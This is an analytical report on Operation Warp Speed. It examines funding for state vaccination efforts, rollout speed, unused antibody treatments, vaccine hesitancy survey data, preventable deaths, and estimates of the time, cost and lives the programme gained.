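By mid-December the federal government had made about $340 million available to the states and other jurisdictions to prepare for vaccination. HHS announced $200 million of it on 23 September and the other $140 million on 15 December, a day after vaccinations began. The Association of State and Territorial Health Officials had wanted $8.75 billion, according to Talking Points Memo, which summarised an investigation by the medical news site STAT. For each American adult, the states had about $1.30 and wanted about $33, while the government was paying Pfizer $39 for the two doses that one person needed. (Providers could also claim a fee from insurers for each injection.)

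STAT reported that Paul Mango, an HHS official, lobbied Congress against sending more money until the states accounted for the first $200 million. Mango accepted that they could use it, but questioned "whether they needed money given all they hadn't used". Other former Trump aides made the same argument in the Washington Examiner's *States sitting on $200M for virus vaccine sent in September*. The states replied that they had no vaccine to give in October and were first spending older grants that were about to expire, according to The Week's *Trump appointees aggressively lobbied against giving states COVID-19 vaccine rollout funds*. The states also could not be sure Congress would provide more. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, called STAT's reporting false and said he had supported money for the states.

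Unspent money is weak evidence that the states did not need more, because a health department is unlikely to hire nurses and rent halls with a small one-off grant for a vaccine that has no delivery date. But the slow spending also suggests that billions of dollars in October would not have been enough without firm delivery dates. Congress approved $4.5 billion in December, and the states began to receive it in January, when they already had the first doses. In March 2021 Congress gave CDC another $7.5 billion for vaccination work, so the two grants together exceeded what the states had asked for.

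### Why officials paid early for factories but not for clinics

The case for spending at risk is stronger for clinics than for a factory. A factory is useful only if a particular vaccine works, but trained vaccinators and a booking system can serve whichever vaccine succeeds. In the earlier worked example, six candidates on three platforms had an 83 percent chance of producing at least one vaccine. If the government would have paid the $8.75 billion later anyway, it would lose the money only in the other 17 percent of cases. If a month was worth $42 billion, then under the break-even rule paying early was worthwhile if it brought vaccination forward by a little over a day. Even if the whole sum were an extra cost, a gain of six days would have covered it. The delay between delivery and injection fell by about six days between mid-January and late March, so a gain of that size was possible,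 but nobody can say how much of it earlier spending would have achieved.

The programme's leaders replied that vaccinating people was not their job. Perna told the Senate that vaccine administration was "outside the scope of the operation's mission". Slaoui said the programme's task was to deliver vaccine to the point of immunization, and that the remaining problems came from overwhelmed local health systems. He added that state officials should have told the programme if they lacked resources, and that "we have never been told that". This seems to conflict with the states' campaign for $8.75 billion, though they were lobbying Congress and he may have meant his own meetings with them. Even so, he said, "Overall, we're failing, because the objective is to immunize."

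The Trump administration had said from the beginning that vaccination was up to the states, with federal help. Vaccination was also harder to buy than doses. Officials could negotiate and sign contracts with six companies themselves, but giving the vaccine took 64 jurisdictions and more than 119,000 enrolled providers, and large grants to states needed a new vote in Congress. Nobody in the programme was responsible for the whole lead time, including injections. In September 2020 GAO recommended a national plan for how the federal agencies, the states and others would coordinate distribution and administration. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed, and in January 2021 GAO reported that the department had not fully carried out the recommendation.

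The programme's officers worked alongside CDC staff in Atlanta, kept in daily contact with state health officials and at times sent teams to help them. The programme also bought more than a billion needles and syringes, set up the care home visits, and built a data system called Tiberius that let federal and state officials track doses. Most of this work concerned tracking and supplies, but the shortage in January was of people and reliable information.

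### What raised the rate in early 2021

Joe Biden took office on 20 January 2021 with a target of 100 million doses in his first 100 days. Vaccinators were then giving close to 0.8 million a day and the number was rising, so the target required only a modest increase. The country reached it on 19 March, after 58 days. Medical Xpress (2021) later described the target as easily achievable despite early doubts.

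Most of the increase in vaccinations came from larger deliveries. States, pharmacies and other recipients received about 8.5 million doses a week in January and an average of 21.1 million a week in the four weeks to 27 March. If the delay between delivery and injection had stayed at 17 days, vaccinators would have given about 129 million doses by 27 March. They gave 147.8 million, so faster clinics and reporting account for roughly 18 million doses, about an eighth of the total. Some of the extra vaccine cost almost nothing, because on 6 January the FDA determined that vaccinators using a syringe that wastes less liquid could draw six doses from a Pfizer vial instead of five.

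Several of the changes that helped clinics began before the new administration took office. Perna dates the partnership with retail pharmacies to November 2020, when states could begin passing some of their doses to pharmacies. The full programme opened in February. In January, CDC announced grants of more than $3 billion, funded by the law that Congress passed in December. The factories that tripled their weekly output had been expanding for months, and no decision made after 20 January could have had much effect on supply before spring.

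The new administration gave states three weeks' notice of their allocations instead of one, which addressed their main complaint and cost very little. It offered to repay their vaccination costs from the federal disaster fund, supplied community health centres directly, and let dentists, paramedics and others give injections. It also opened mass vaccination centres, the largest designed for 6,000 people a day. These attracted attention but gave a small share of all injections. Active-duty troops, who staffed many of them, had given about 5 million injections by 22 June. Pharmacies mattered much more, handling 29 percent of deliveries in early April and 92 percent by mid-July.

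Slaoui resented news reports that the Trump administration had left no plan. GAO found that both administrations' plans, CDC's guidance of autumn 2020 and the White House strategy of January 2021, described the programmes in general terms without detailing how the agencies would coordinate. As before, state officials often did not know how many doses the federal government was sending to pharmacies and health centres in their area under the new programmes, so they could not tell which sites still needed doses from the state's supply. This problem eased in the spring as vaccine became plentiful.

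### Antibody treatments left on the shelf

The programme also bought monoclonal antibodies at risk. These are laboratory-made copies of the proteins the immune system uses to block a virus, and doctors gave them to high-risk patients to keep mild COVID-19 from becoming severe. The FDA authorized the first two before the end of 2020, and the programme sent out 80,000 doses within 48 hours. Perna said the treatments cut the risk of hospitalization and death by 70 percent in high-risk patients.

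By 25 February 2021 the programme had shipped 850,000 courses to more than 5,000 places, but Perna estimated that doctors had treated only 300,000 to 470,000 people. At least 380,000 courses, or 45 percent, and possibly as many as 550,000 were therefore still unused. Some of these were ordinary stock on hand, but that alone would not explain so large a gap for a treatment that patients needed urgently in the worst winter of the pandemic.

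Antibody treatments were hard to deliver in time because a patient had to notice symptoms, get a test and its result, find a doctor willing to prescribe the treatment, and reach a site that could give an infusion to an infectious person, all within ten days of falling ill. If two-thirds of eligible patients got a result in time, two-thirds of those got a prescription, and half of those reached an infusion site, only 22 percent would be treated, and buying more antibodies wouldn't change that. When someone misses a vaccine appointment, the dose can go to someone else the next day and the person can come back later, but a patient who misses the ten-day window can no longer benefit from the treatment.

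Perna credited the treatments with preventing up to 22,000 hospitalizations and 9,000 deaths. The death figure looks high, since it implies that two in five of the patients kept out of hospital would have died. If treating 470,000 patients prevented 22,000 hospitalizations, the 380,000 unused courses could have prevented about 18,000 more. The programme had begun seven pilot schemes to bring the treatment to care homes, dialysis centres, community health centres and patients' own homes. It had also bought another 2.35 million doses.

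## Demand for the vaccine once supply caught up

Daily injections peaked in April 2021, the month the last states opened vaccination to everyone aged 16 and over. Officials expected to have enough vaccine for every adult by about the end of May, so the pace of vaccination now depended on how many people wanted a dose. The lead time therefore also depended on *uptake*, the share of people offered a product who accept it.

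### Where coverage levelled off

By 4 July 2021, 67 percent of adults had received at least one dose, just short of President Biden's target of 70 percent. The country reached the target on 2 August, after about 8 million more adults had received a first dose. At April's pace, clinics could have administered about 16 million doses, enough to give each of them two, in under six days.

By 17 August 2022, the CDC had counted 262 million people with at least one dose, or 79 percent of the population, and 224 million, or 67 percent, who had completed the first course. By that count, about 38 million people started the course but didn't finish it, though some of them probably got a second dose that a different clinic recorded as a first.

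This result looks better against flu vaccination than against the coverage thought necessary for herd immunity. Only 45.3 percent of adults had a flu vaccine in the winter of 2018–19, according to *Quantifying the Impact of Public Perceptions on Vaccine Acceptance Using Behavioral Economics* (Hursh, Strickland and colleagues, 2020). Estimates in 2020 of the coverage needed for herd immunity, the point at which too few people can catch a virus for it to keep spreading, ranged from 55 to 82 percent.

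The gaps between groups were already visible in February 2021, when Pew Research Center's *Growing Share of Americans Say They Plan To Get a COVID-19 Vaccine* (2021) reported on a survey of 10,121 adults. Overall, 69 percent had received a dose or planned to. The share was 83 percent among Democrats, 56 percent among Republicans, and 85 percent among people aged 65 and over. Among upper-income adults, 27 percent had already received a dose, compared with 14 percent of lower-income adults. By late May, 37 percent of adults still had no dose, and KFF, a health research organisation, found that they were younger than other adults and more likely to be Republican.

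Before any vaccine existed, Americans were somewhat more reluctant to be vaccinated than people in several similar countries. In May 2020, 25 percent of Americans and 20 percent of Canadians said they would refuse a vaccine, according to *A Proactive Approach for Managing COVID-19*. Surveys from March and April found 14 percent in Italy and Australia and 26 percent in France. These intentions are a rough guide to the coverage each country later reached.

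### Whether speed cost trust

Willingness to take a vaccine fell sharply while the programme was running, then recovered. Pew asked similar questions four times.

| Date of survey | Adults surveyed | Would definitely or probably take a vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| 29 April to 5 May 2020 | 10,957 | 72% |
| 8 to 13 September 2020 | 10,093 | 51% |
| November 2020 | About 12,650 | 60% |
| 16 to 21 February 2021 | 10,121 | 69%, including 19% who already had a dose |

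The September results in Pew Research Center's *U.S. Public Now Divided Over Whether To Get COVID-19 Vaccine* (2020) suggest that speed was a large part of the problem. Seventy-eight percent of respondents worried more that approval would move too fast, while 20 percent worried more that it would move too slowly. Among Democrats, 86 percent were more worried about approval moving too fast, as were 69 percent of Republicans.

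People also feared that political pressure would rush the vaccine. On 2 September 2020 the CDC told states to be ready to distribute a vaccine by 1 November, two days before the presidential election. In a telephone poll of 1,199 adults that ended the next day, KFF (2020) found that 62 percent were worried that the Trump administration would push the FDA into approving a vaccine without making sure it was safe and effective. The figure was 85 percent among Democrats and 35 percent among Republicans. Only 42 percent of adults said they would want a free vaccine if the FDA approved it before the election.

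Willingness then rose by 18 points in five months, although the programme had not slowed down and the companies had authorized vaccines ready sooner than most people expected. Between the September and February surveys, the FDA published its rule on two months of follow-up, the election passed, the trials reported about 95 percent efficacy, and millions of people were vaccinated without serious harm. The share of Americans with little or no confidence in vaccine research fell from 35 percent in September to 25 percent in a November survey cited in *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccine Attitudes as Expressed in U.S. FDA Public Commentary*.

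After September, willingness to be vaccinated rose from 58 to 83 percent among Democrats, from 44 to 56 percent among Republicans, and from 32 to 61 percent among Black adults. Much of the September fear was reversible, and it probably had more to do with who was in charge and whether evidence would come first than with how long development took. Nobody can separate the effect of the trial results from that of the election, because both came in November.

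In June 2020, Hursh and colleagues tested more directly whether the speed of development affected people's willingness to take a vaccine. They recruited 534 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and gave each a description of two free, FDA-approved vaccines. One had taken 18 months and gone through a standard, rigorous evaluation, while the other had taken six months under Operation Warp Speed. Participants stated whether they would take each vaccine at different levels of efficacy. At 50 percent efficacy, 68.8 percent said they would take the standard vaccine and 58.8 percent the fast one.

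That ten-point loss probably overstates the damage done by speed or by the name. Participants were told that the FDA had relaxed some of its strict criteria for the fast vaccine, so they were also reacting to a lower standard. The researchers based the description on news coverage that spring and acknowledged that it was not completely accurate about the programme. The sample was also not nationally representative.

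The results also suggest that high efficacy could make up for the lower acceptance of a vaccine developed quickly. Multiplying the share of people who would accept a vaccine by its efficacy gives an estimate of the share it would protect. To protect 70 percent of people, a standard vaccine needed to be 81.7 percent effective and a quickly developed one 86.7 percent. Pfizer's and Moderna's vaccines were about 95 percent effective, above both thresholds.

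The name "Operation Warp Speed" does not seem to have helped demand. Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious disease scientist, disliked it because he thought it implied carelessness. In one 2020 survey, only 11 percent of people said that a recommendation from Operation Warp Speed would make them more likely to take a vaccine, according to *Confidence and Receptivity for COVID-19 Vaccines*, a review of such surveys. When the Biden administration dropped the name, Slaoui told *Science*, in the interview that the Pulitzer Center republished, that he saw no added value in the change and put it down to politics. The effect of the change on uptake cannot be measured because deliveries, eligibility and the president all changed in the same weeks.

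### Reasons that had little to do with speed

About a fifth to a quarter of Americans rejected a vaccine at every stage, including before the programme existed. In an early survey of 1,056 adults cited in *Factors Associated With US Adults' Likelihood of Accepting COVID-19 Vaccination*, 20 percent said they would not take one and 31 percent were unsure. In November 2020, 21 percent did not intend to get vaccinated and were "pretty certain" that more information would not change their minds, according to a Pew release reported by YubaNet (2020). In August 2022, 21 percent of the population had no dose. The groups were not made up of the same people, and the last figure includes children. Still, willingness seems to have fallen during 2020 mostly among people who were open to persuasion.

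People who rarely take vaccines were also reluctant to take the COVID-19 vaccine. In the experiment by Hursh and colleagues, about 81 percent of those who had received a flu vaccine in the previous three years would accept the standard COVID-19 vaccine at 50 percent efficacy, compared with 50 percent of those who had not. That gap is three times as large as the gap in acceptance between the standard and fast vaccines.

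The partisan gap in vaccine demand is harder to explain by the speed of development. Republicans were much less worried than Democrats that the FDA would rush, yet by February they were 27 points less willing to get vaccinated. KFF's September poll suggests that distrust of the CDC and misconceptions about the virus are more likely causes. Between April and September 2020, the share of Republicans who trusted the CDC for reliable information on the virus fell from 90 to 60 percent. In the same poll, 73 percent of Republicans and 25 percent of Democrats held at least one of six misconceptions, such as that wearing a mask is harmful. The poll did not test whether these beliefs led people to refuse a vaccine, but Hursh and colleagues found that people with stronger conspiracy beliefs demanded a more effective one.

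Many people saw little need for a vaccine. In Pew's February survey, 42 percent of those not planning to get one gave this as a major reason, and a quarter of all adults thought they had already had the virus. The campaign's success strengthened the view that vaccination was unnecessary. By June 2021, half of unvaccinated adults thought cases were so low that nobody else needed the vaccine, according to U.S. Pharmacist. Within weeks, the Delta variant was spreading in states with low vaccination rates.

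Poor access also kept some people from getting vaccinated, though probably fewer. Among employed people without a dose in May 2021, 21 percent told KFF that paid time off to get vaccinated and recover would make them more likely to get the shot.

How important speed appears also depends on how pollsters ask. In February, Pew gave people who did not plan to get vaccinated a list of reasons, and 67 percent marked as a major reason that the vaccines had been developed and tested too quickly. In June, KFF asked unvaccinated people to give their main reason in their own words. Sixteen percent said the vaccine was too new, too unknown or not tested enough, 21 percent mentioned side effects and 12 percent saw no need for it. People may agree with reasons on a list that did not decide the matter for them, so KFF's 16 percent is probably the better guide.

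### What changed people's minds

KFF (2021) asked a national sample about their vaccination plans in January 2021 and surveyed 878 of the same people again in June. The shares of all adults below are approximate and calculated from KFF's percentages.

| Plan in January 2021 | Share of all adults | Had a dose by June | Still without a dose, as a share of all adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already had a dose | 8% | All | None |
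| As soon as possible | 42% | 92% | 3% |
| Wait and see | 30% | 54% | 14% |
| Only if required, or definitely not | 21% | 24% | 16% |

People who were eager for the vaccine or opposed to it mostly did what they had said they would. About 16 percent of all adults had said they would wait but got a dose within five months, and another 5 percent got one after saying they would refuse or wait for a requirement. A quarter of this 21 percent said they were persuaded by seeing others get vaccinated without side effects. In the same group, 11 percent said a doctor or other health provider had persuaded them, and 8 percent mentioned pressure from friends and family. The survey relied on people's own explanations, which may leave out causes they did not notice.

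Rewards looked weaker in the polls. In a May 2021 KFF poll reported by Axios (2021), 15 percent of unvaccinated adults said that $100 from their state would make them more likely to get vaccinated, and 11 percent said the same of free tickets to a game or concert. For full FDA approval, the figure was 32 percent. If everyone who gave these answers had followed through, the $100 would have raised coverage among adults by about 6 percentage points, the tickets by 4 and full approval by 12. The true effects were very likely smaller, because being "more likely" to get vaccinated is not the same as deciding to do it. However, a poll can also miss an effect, since few people like to admit that money would sway them.

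Only a trial can settle whether a payment, a reminder or a doctor's message gets more people vaccinated. Officials would offer these to people chosen at random, then compare how many in each group got vaccinated. Such a trial costs little because the clinics and records that serve the campaign can also supply the data.

Requirements seem to have led some people to get vaccinated when reassurance had not. Job rules and travel were among the most common reasons for getting vaccinated given by members of KFF's panel who had said in January 2021 that they would refuse or wait for a requirement. But the group was small, and three-quarters of it still had no dose in June. In September 2021 Biden announced that federal employees would have to get vaccinated, and that companies with more than 100 employees would have to test any who did not. The Supreme Court blocked the rule for companies, and the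 government withdrew it in January 2022, before anyone could see what a national requirement would do.

### Deaths among unvaccinated adults

Jia, Hanage and colleagues (2023) estimated that a full first course of the vaccine would have prevented about 232,000 deaths among unvaccinated adults between 30 May 2021 and 3 September 2022 (*Estimated preventable COVID-19-associated deaths due to non-vaccination in the United States*).

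The researchers used records from 30 states and cities with 68 percent of the US population. For each week and age group, they subtracted the death rate among people who had completed the first course from the rate among people with no dose, then multiplied the difference by the number of unvaccinated people. For example, if an age group had 10 million unvaccinated people dying at a rate of 5 per 100,000 in a week, and the rate among the vaccinated was 1 per 100,000, vaccination would have prevented 400 deaths that week. The total for the 30 places was 158,000 deaths, which the researchers scaled up to the whole country.

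About 144,000 of the 232,000 deaths came from infections found before 5 December 2021, by which time vaccine had been plentiful for months. People under 65 accounted for 41 percent.

The method assumes that vaccinated and unvaccinated people of the same age differed only in the vaccine. If unvaccinated people also took fewer precautions, they would have died at a higher rate even with a vaccine, and the estimate is too high. If more of them had some immunity from an earlier infection, or fewer had serious illnesses, the estimate is too low. The researchers had no data to adjust for any of this. Their range of 214,000 to 250,000 covers only statistical error, so the real uncertainty is wider. They also left out infections that unvaccinated people would not have passed on if they had been vaccinated. The estimate includes some people who had not refused a vaccine, because the records don't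 show whether someone refused or had trouble getting an appointment or time off work.

### Acceptance work that could have started in 2020

If better preparation had persuaded one in twenty of the unvaccinated to get vaccinated, spread evenly across ages and weeks, it would have prevented about 11,600 deaths. Ahuja and colleagues' assumptions imply a value of roughly $1 million per death prevented. At that value, the gain would have been worth more than $11 billion, close to the $13 billion the government had committed to the whole programme by the end of 2020.

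Some of the preparation was nearly free. Officials could have chosen a name that did not suggest haste, and the White House could have let the FDA publish its evidence rules without delaying them for several weeks in an election season. Other work needed money but did not depend on which vaccine succeeded. While the vaccine trials were recruiting, health departments could have briefed family doctors, arranged paid time off with employers, and designed trials of payments and reminders. Pfizer's shipments were too large for most doctors' offices, which made it harder to use family doctors, one of the more persuasive sources people named.

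Full approval depended partly on six months of safety follow-up. Half of the participants in Pfizer's trial had reached six months by about the middle of March 2021, and the FDA licensed the vaccine on 23 August. Some of the five months in between went on the company's application and the agency's review. With extra staff, the company and the FDA might have done more of that work during the follow-up. An earlier licence would have reached the wait-and-see group before the Delta wave, though nobody knows how many of them would have been vaccinated because of it.

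Money could not have changed party loyalties or the election date in time, or given people a habit of taking vaccines. No campaign in 2020 could have shown hesitant people that their friends had taken the vaccine and were fine. They could see that only as willing people got their doses, so the delays at clinics in January 2021 probably also delayed some of those who were waiting to see how others fared.

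## Estimating how many months the money bought

Any estimate of the months Operation Warp Speed gained rests on a *counterfactual*, a guess about how long Americans would have waited for a vaccine without it. A sensible guess assumes that development would still have been hurried and received a lot of public money. HHS was already funding Janssen and Moderna when the government announced the programme, and Pfizer and BioNTech had begun their combined trial about two weeks before the announcement.

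Many published claims use a much weaker comparison. *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*, an economic study by D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues, credits the programme with cutting a ten-year timeline to ten months. Sceptics in May 2020 pointed out that no vaccine against a new pathogen had taken less than four years, according to BioCentury's *Slaoui on Warp Speed's successes, limitations and lessons* (2021). That record depends on what counts as new. A reader of the blog Maximum Progress objected that in 1957 manufacturers delivered 40 million doses of a flu vaccine within about six months of a virus sample reaching the United States. Those manufacturers were adapting an existing product, as the mRNA companies partly did in 2020.

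These figures show how fast vaccine developers moved in 2020, but not how much of the speed came from the programme. Economists who put a number on the programme's share have mostly assumed that number. Ahuja and colleagues used three or six months, and D'Souza and colleagues adopted the three-month figure. Alex Tabarrok, in testimony published by the Mercatus Center as *Vaccinations and the Economic Recovery in 2021*, said only that the programme deserved a significant part, but certainly not all, of the credit for the vaccines' value.

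### Authorization, doses and insurance

The programme could have saved time in three ways. Paying for trials could bring authorization forward. Paying for factories could provide more doses at authorization and in the weeks after. Paying for several vaccines could protect the country if the leading ones failed.

The protection that backup vaccines gave is easy to undervalue because both leading vaccines worked. About 92 percent of fully vaccinated Americans received an mRNA vaccine, according to *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines* (Lalani, Nagar and colleagues, 2023). Suppose that in the summer of 2020 there was a one-in-three chance that both leading vaccines would fail, and that having four others under way would then shorten the wait by six months. Backing those four had an expected saving of two months, although a count of months actually gained would be zero.

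Mixing platforms can justify backing a weaker candidate. D'Souza and colleagues give an example using the 2020 odds from Athey and colleagues. The four candidates with the best individual chances, 28.8 percent each, together had a 63 percent chance of producing at least one success, and three of them used inactivated virus. Replacing one of those three with an mRNA vaccine, which had only a 21.6 percent chance of success, raises the combined chance to 66 percent.

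### Whether the FDA would have acted later

Pfizer is the best evidence that the programme hardly changed the date of the first authorization. The company refused federal development money, paid for its own trial and was the first to apply to the FDA. It had agreed to work with BioNTech in March 2020, four months before the US government ordered any doses. BioNTech received a German government grant of up to €375 million, but only in September, when the phase 3 trial was already under way.

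The American order guaranteed Pfizer a buyer, which probably made it easier to spend heavily before the results. But a large company with a working vaccine in a pandemic was unlikely to lack customers. Pfizer also benefited from quick decisions at the FDA. D'Souza and colleagues report that the agency once went from a letter to published guidance in two weeks, which typically takes a year. The quick decisions saved time for every company and cost almost nothing, and the FDA might have made them without the programme.

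Moderna is the best evidence that the money saved time. It had never brought a product to market, and D'Souza and colleagues doubt that a company of its size could have quickly raised enough money for a large trial and factories. Lalani and colleagues count about $1.8 billion from the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) for Moderna's trials, and another $490 million from the NIH for trials of mRNA vaccines. The programme also equipped trial sites and got companies to measure results in the same way. Moderna might have found some of the money elsewhere, since it raised about $1.3 billion by selling shares in May 2020, but by then the government had already promised it up to $483 million.

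So the first authorization would probably have come within a few weeks of 11 December anyway, but Moderna's could have come several months later than it did. That delay would mostly have reduced supply. In the spring of 2021, officials expected Pfizer and Moderna to deliver enough vaccine for 200 million people by the end of May, about half from each. Without Moderna, there would have been enough mRNA vaccine for only about 100 million people, well under half of the country's adults.

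The stock ready at authorization mattered less. Officials had 6.4 million Pfizer doses ready to release within 24 hours, less than Pfizer and Moderna together produced in a week that winter. The programme was also relying on Pfizer for more than two-thirds of the vaccine expected in late 2020, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2021). Most of the earliest doses therefore came from Pfizer, the company that needed the programme least. By spring, the programme was contributing much more through Moderna's federally funded output and the priority ratings for scarce supplies.

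### Britain, the European Union, Russia and China

Other governments give some idea of what would have happened with different policies, though none of them is a clean comparison.

| Government | First authorization | Vaccine | Phase 3 results available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | June 2020 (military), July 2020 (selected workers) | CanSino, then inactivated vaccines | No |
| Russia | 11 August 2020 | Sputnik V | No |
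| Britain | 2 December 2020 | Pfizer/BioNTech | Yes |
| United States | 11 December 2020 | Pfizer/BioNTech | Yes |
| European Union | 21 December 2020 | Pfizer/BioNTech | Yes |

Comparing authorization dates does not show whether Operation Warp Speed sped up authorization. Britain, the United States and the European Union all authorized the Pfizer vaccine within 19 days of one another, although only the United States had the programme. All three regulators relied on the same Pfizer trial, so anything the programme did to hurry that trial would have helped all of them equally. The differences in timing reflect the regulators more than the funding. Britain's regulator authorized the vaccine nine days before the FDA did, for reasons unrelated to money.

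Russia and China went faster by accepting less evidence. Russia registered Sputnik V after trials in 76 people. This added risk for the people vaccinated, which Operation Warp Speed had promised not to do, and it saved less time than the authorization dates suggest. Russia did not start large-scale public vaccination until December 2020, and China had given roughly 4.5 million doses by the end of the year, enough for a tiny part of its population. Neither country made enough vaccine to benefit much from early authorization.

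The largest differences among the three Western authorities came after authorization. By the end of March 2021, about 46 percent of people in Britain had received at least one dose, compared with about 29 percent in the United States and 12 percent in the European Union. The EU had signed its contract with Pfizer in November 2020, after the first results and four months after Britain and the United States ordered. It reached about 29 percent around the middle of May, roughly six weeks after the United States.

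Those six weeks are the most direct evidence of how much time early ordering bought, but the programme wasn't responsible for all of them. European factories exported many doses while American ones mostly supplied the home market, so part of the American lead came from leaving other buyers with fewer doses. Britain's lead over the United States owed a lot to its decision to delay second doses by up to 12 weeks, which let it give more people a first dose from the same supply.

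### What the public paid

Estimates of the cost differ mainly because they count different things.

| Who gives the figure | What it covers | Total ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Tabarrok | The programme, in round terms | 15 |
| Congressional Research Service, cited by D'Souza and colleagues | The programme's budget | 18 |
| Two former HHS officials, cited by D'Souza and colleagues | The programme's spending | 26–30 |
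| Lalani and colleagues | mRNA vaccines only, 1985 to March 2022 | 31.9 |
| BARDA, cited by Lalani and colleagues | Its own vaccine spending through 2021 | 40 |

Lalani and colleagues also counted money spent before the pandemic. They identified 205 researchers behind four inventions the vaccines depend on: the fat particles, the modified mRNA, the stabilised spike and the methods for using mRNA as a vaccine. They then searched for federal grants to those researchers and scored how closely each grant related to the inventions. Directly related spending before 2020 came to $337 million, an average of less than $10 million a year over 35 years. That total includes $148 million from BARDA for a Moderna vaccine against Zika.

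The true figure is probably higher, since the total leaves out 603 grants worth $5.9 billion that were only indirectly related. Even at a higher figure, this early research was a bargain, because Moderna and the NIH could not have settled their design in two days without it.

Most of the pandemic spending, $29.2 billion, bought 2 billion doses, half of them for donation abroad. The government spent another $2.2 billion on trials and $108 million on manufacturing and basic research combined. It would have bought most of the doses for Americans anyway, perhaps a few months later, so going faster cost much less than the total.

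### Lives saved by vaccines and by speed

Estimates of lives saved usually compare the actual vaccination campaign with a world that had no vaccine at all.

| Area and period | Deaths prevented | Source |
|---|---|---|
| United States, early months of 2021 | 140,000 | RAND Corporation, reported in SciTechDaily's *Early COVID-19 Vaccine Campaign in US Prevented 3 Million Cases* (2021) |
| United States, first ten months | 235,000 | Steele and others, cited by D'Souza and colleagues |
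| United States, first year | 1.1 million | Estimate cited by Lalani and colleagues |
| World, first year | 14.4 million (13.7–15.9 million) | Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* |
| World, 2020 to October 2024 | 2.5 million (1.4–4.0 million) | Ioannidis and others, reported by HealthDay (2025) |

Differences in method must account for most of the almost fivefold gap between the two American estimates, because the periods they cover differ by only two months. A model that lets an unvaccinated epidemic run on will produce a very large death toll, especially if people in the model do not become more careful as deaths rise. The global estimates differ even more. Watson and colleagues fitted a model of transmission to reported deaths in 185 countries, then removed the vaccine from the model. Ioannidis and colleagues covered a longer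 period but arrived at about a sixth of the Watson figure. Their range of 1.4 to 4.0 million is far below the Watson range, so neither range captures the real uncertainty.

The programme's own contribution is the value of getting vaccines sooner and in larger amounts, because a company that took no development money made the first one. Writers often credit the programme with all of these lives. Conversable Economist (2021), an economics blog, suggested that the programme's $18 billion may have had "the highest benefit-to-cost ratio of any government program that has ever existed". RealClearHealth's *The Truth About Operation Warp Speed* (2025), an opinion piece by a researcher, put the first-year benefit of vaccines and treatments at $930 billion in economic activity and $371 billion from fewer excess deaths. Both assessments would be fair if there would have been no vaccines without the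 programme.

The blog Maximum Progress tried to estimate how many American lives an earlier rollout would have saved. Its simpler method reduces each week's deaths according to how many more people would have been vaccinated by then. Unvaccinated people were dying at about 16.6 times the rate of vaccinated people, so in a week with 20,000 deaths, vaccinating another 10 percent of the population would have prevented about 1,900. The other method uses a model that moves people between susceptible, infected and recovered groups, so preventing one infection also prevents the ones that would have followed. The model also allows for people becoming more cautious as deaths rise.

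| Approval date | Lives saved, simple method | Lives saved, transmission model |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-November 2020 | 17,000 | 112,000 |
| October 2020 | 63,000 | 228,000 |
| August 2020 | 130,000 | 350,000 |

The simple method is almost certainly too low because it ignores infections prevented in other people and treats the extra vaccinated people as a random group, although the first doses went to those most likely to die. The transmission model may be too high if vaccine supply could not have kept up. The blog used both models only to estimate the effect of earlier approval, but a month's delay would probably have caused additional deaths in the same broad range.

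By the same estimates, closing the nine-day gap between British and American authorization would have saved roughly 5,000 to 36,000 lives, if the effect is proportional to the time gained. Doses were ready, so the FDA could have saved some of those people by meeting sooner.

The blog's larger proposal was a human challenge trial, in which researchers vaccinate a few hundred volunteers and then deliberately infect them. The author thought this could have brought the rollout forward to August 2020, which seems optimistic. Researchers would first have had to find a dose of virus that reliably infects people without making them very ill, and Britain's first COVID-19 challenge study did not begin until March 2021. A trial in young, healthy volunteers would also have shown little about protection in older people, and a few hundred volunteers could not have met the FDA's requirement for safety data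 on thousands. Still, challenge trials were a possible way to save months that Operation Warp Speed never tried, because the obstacle was ethical and regulatory.

### Cost per month under low and high assumptions

The following figures are illustrations, not estimates. The low case assumes the programme gained one month, which is plausible if Pfizer's date would have been the same without it and part of the US lead over Europe came from keeping doses in the United States. The high case assumes six months, the figure Ahuja and colleagues thought reasonable for factories funded early in 2020.

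| Cost counted | Cost per month if one month gained ($ billion) | Cost per month if six months gained ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Higher estimate of all spending, $30 billion | 30 | 5 |
| Lower estimate of all spending, $18 billion | 18 | 3 |
| Rough estimate of extra spending, $7 billion | 7 | 1.2 |

The last row adds two amounts, the $2.4 billion that Lalani and colleagues count for mRNA trials, research and factories during the pandemic and the $4.6 billion in first orders for the three vaccines that missed the main campaign. The total leaves out some development awards, but also includes orders that the government could have cancelled for less than full price.

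The value of a month depends on which month the programme gained. Ahuja and colleagues' figures imply that finishing vaccination a month sooner would have been worth about $42 billion, because the people most at risk would already have had their doses. In their model, having the programme's capacity three months earlier, which would also have brought forward those first doses, would have been worth $390 billion, or $130 billion a month. The second figure fits the programme better because the programme paid for early doses as well as late ones. At $130 billion a month, gaining about four days would cover a cost of $18 billion. Even with the higher cost and the lower monthly value, the programme needed to gain only about three weeks to pay for itself.

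Doubts about the size of the gain therefore don't undermine the case for the programme as a whole, but they matter for individual purchases. The money for Moderna's trials and factories probably bought much more time than the Pfizer order, although the two companies received similar prices per dose.

### Conditions for using the model again

*How to Replicate the Success of Operation Warp Speed* (Robertson and Wu, 2023), a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, sets two conditions for reusing the approach. Most of the people involved, including the public, federal leaders and companies, have to agree on an urgent and specific goal. The basic research also has to be finished, leaving only the development and scale-up of a particular product. The memo suggests that the technology should at least have worked in a laboratory as part of a partly assembled system.

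The memo recommends five mechanisms: a joint leadership team from several agencies, coordination with companies, use of spare private capacity, guaranteed demand, and several competing projects. Most of these come from the vaccine programme. It also recommends forecasting adoption before starting, which Operation Warp Speed did badly. The memo draws on a conference attended by the programme's own former leaders and studies a single success, so it cannot show which of the five mechanisms mattered.

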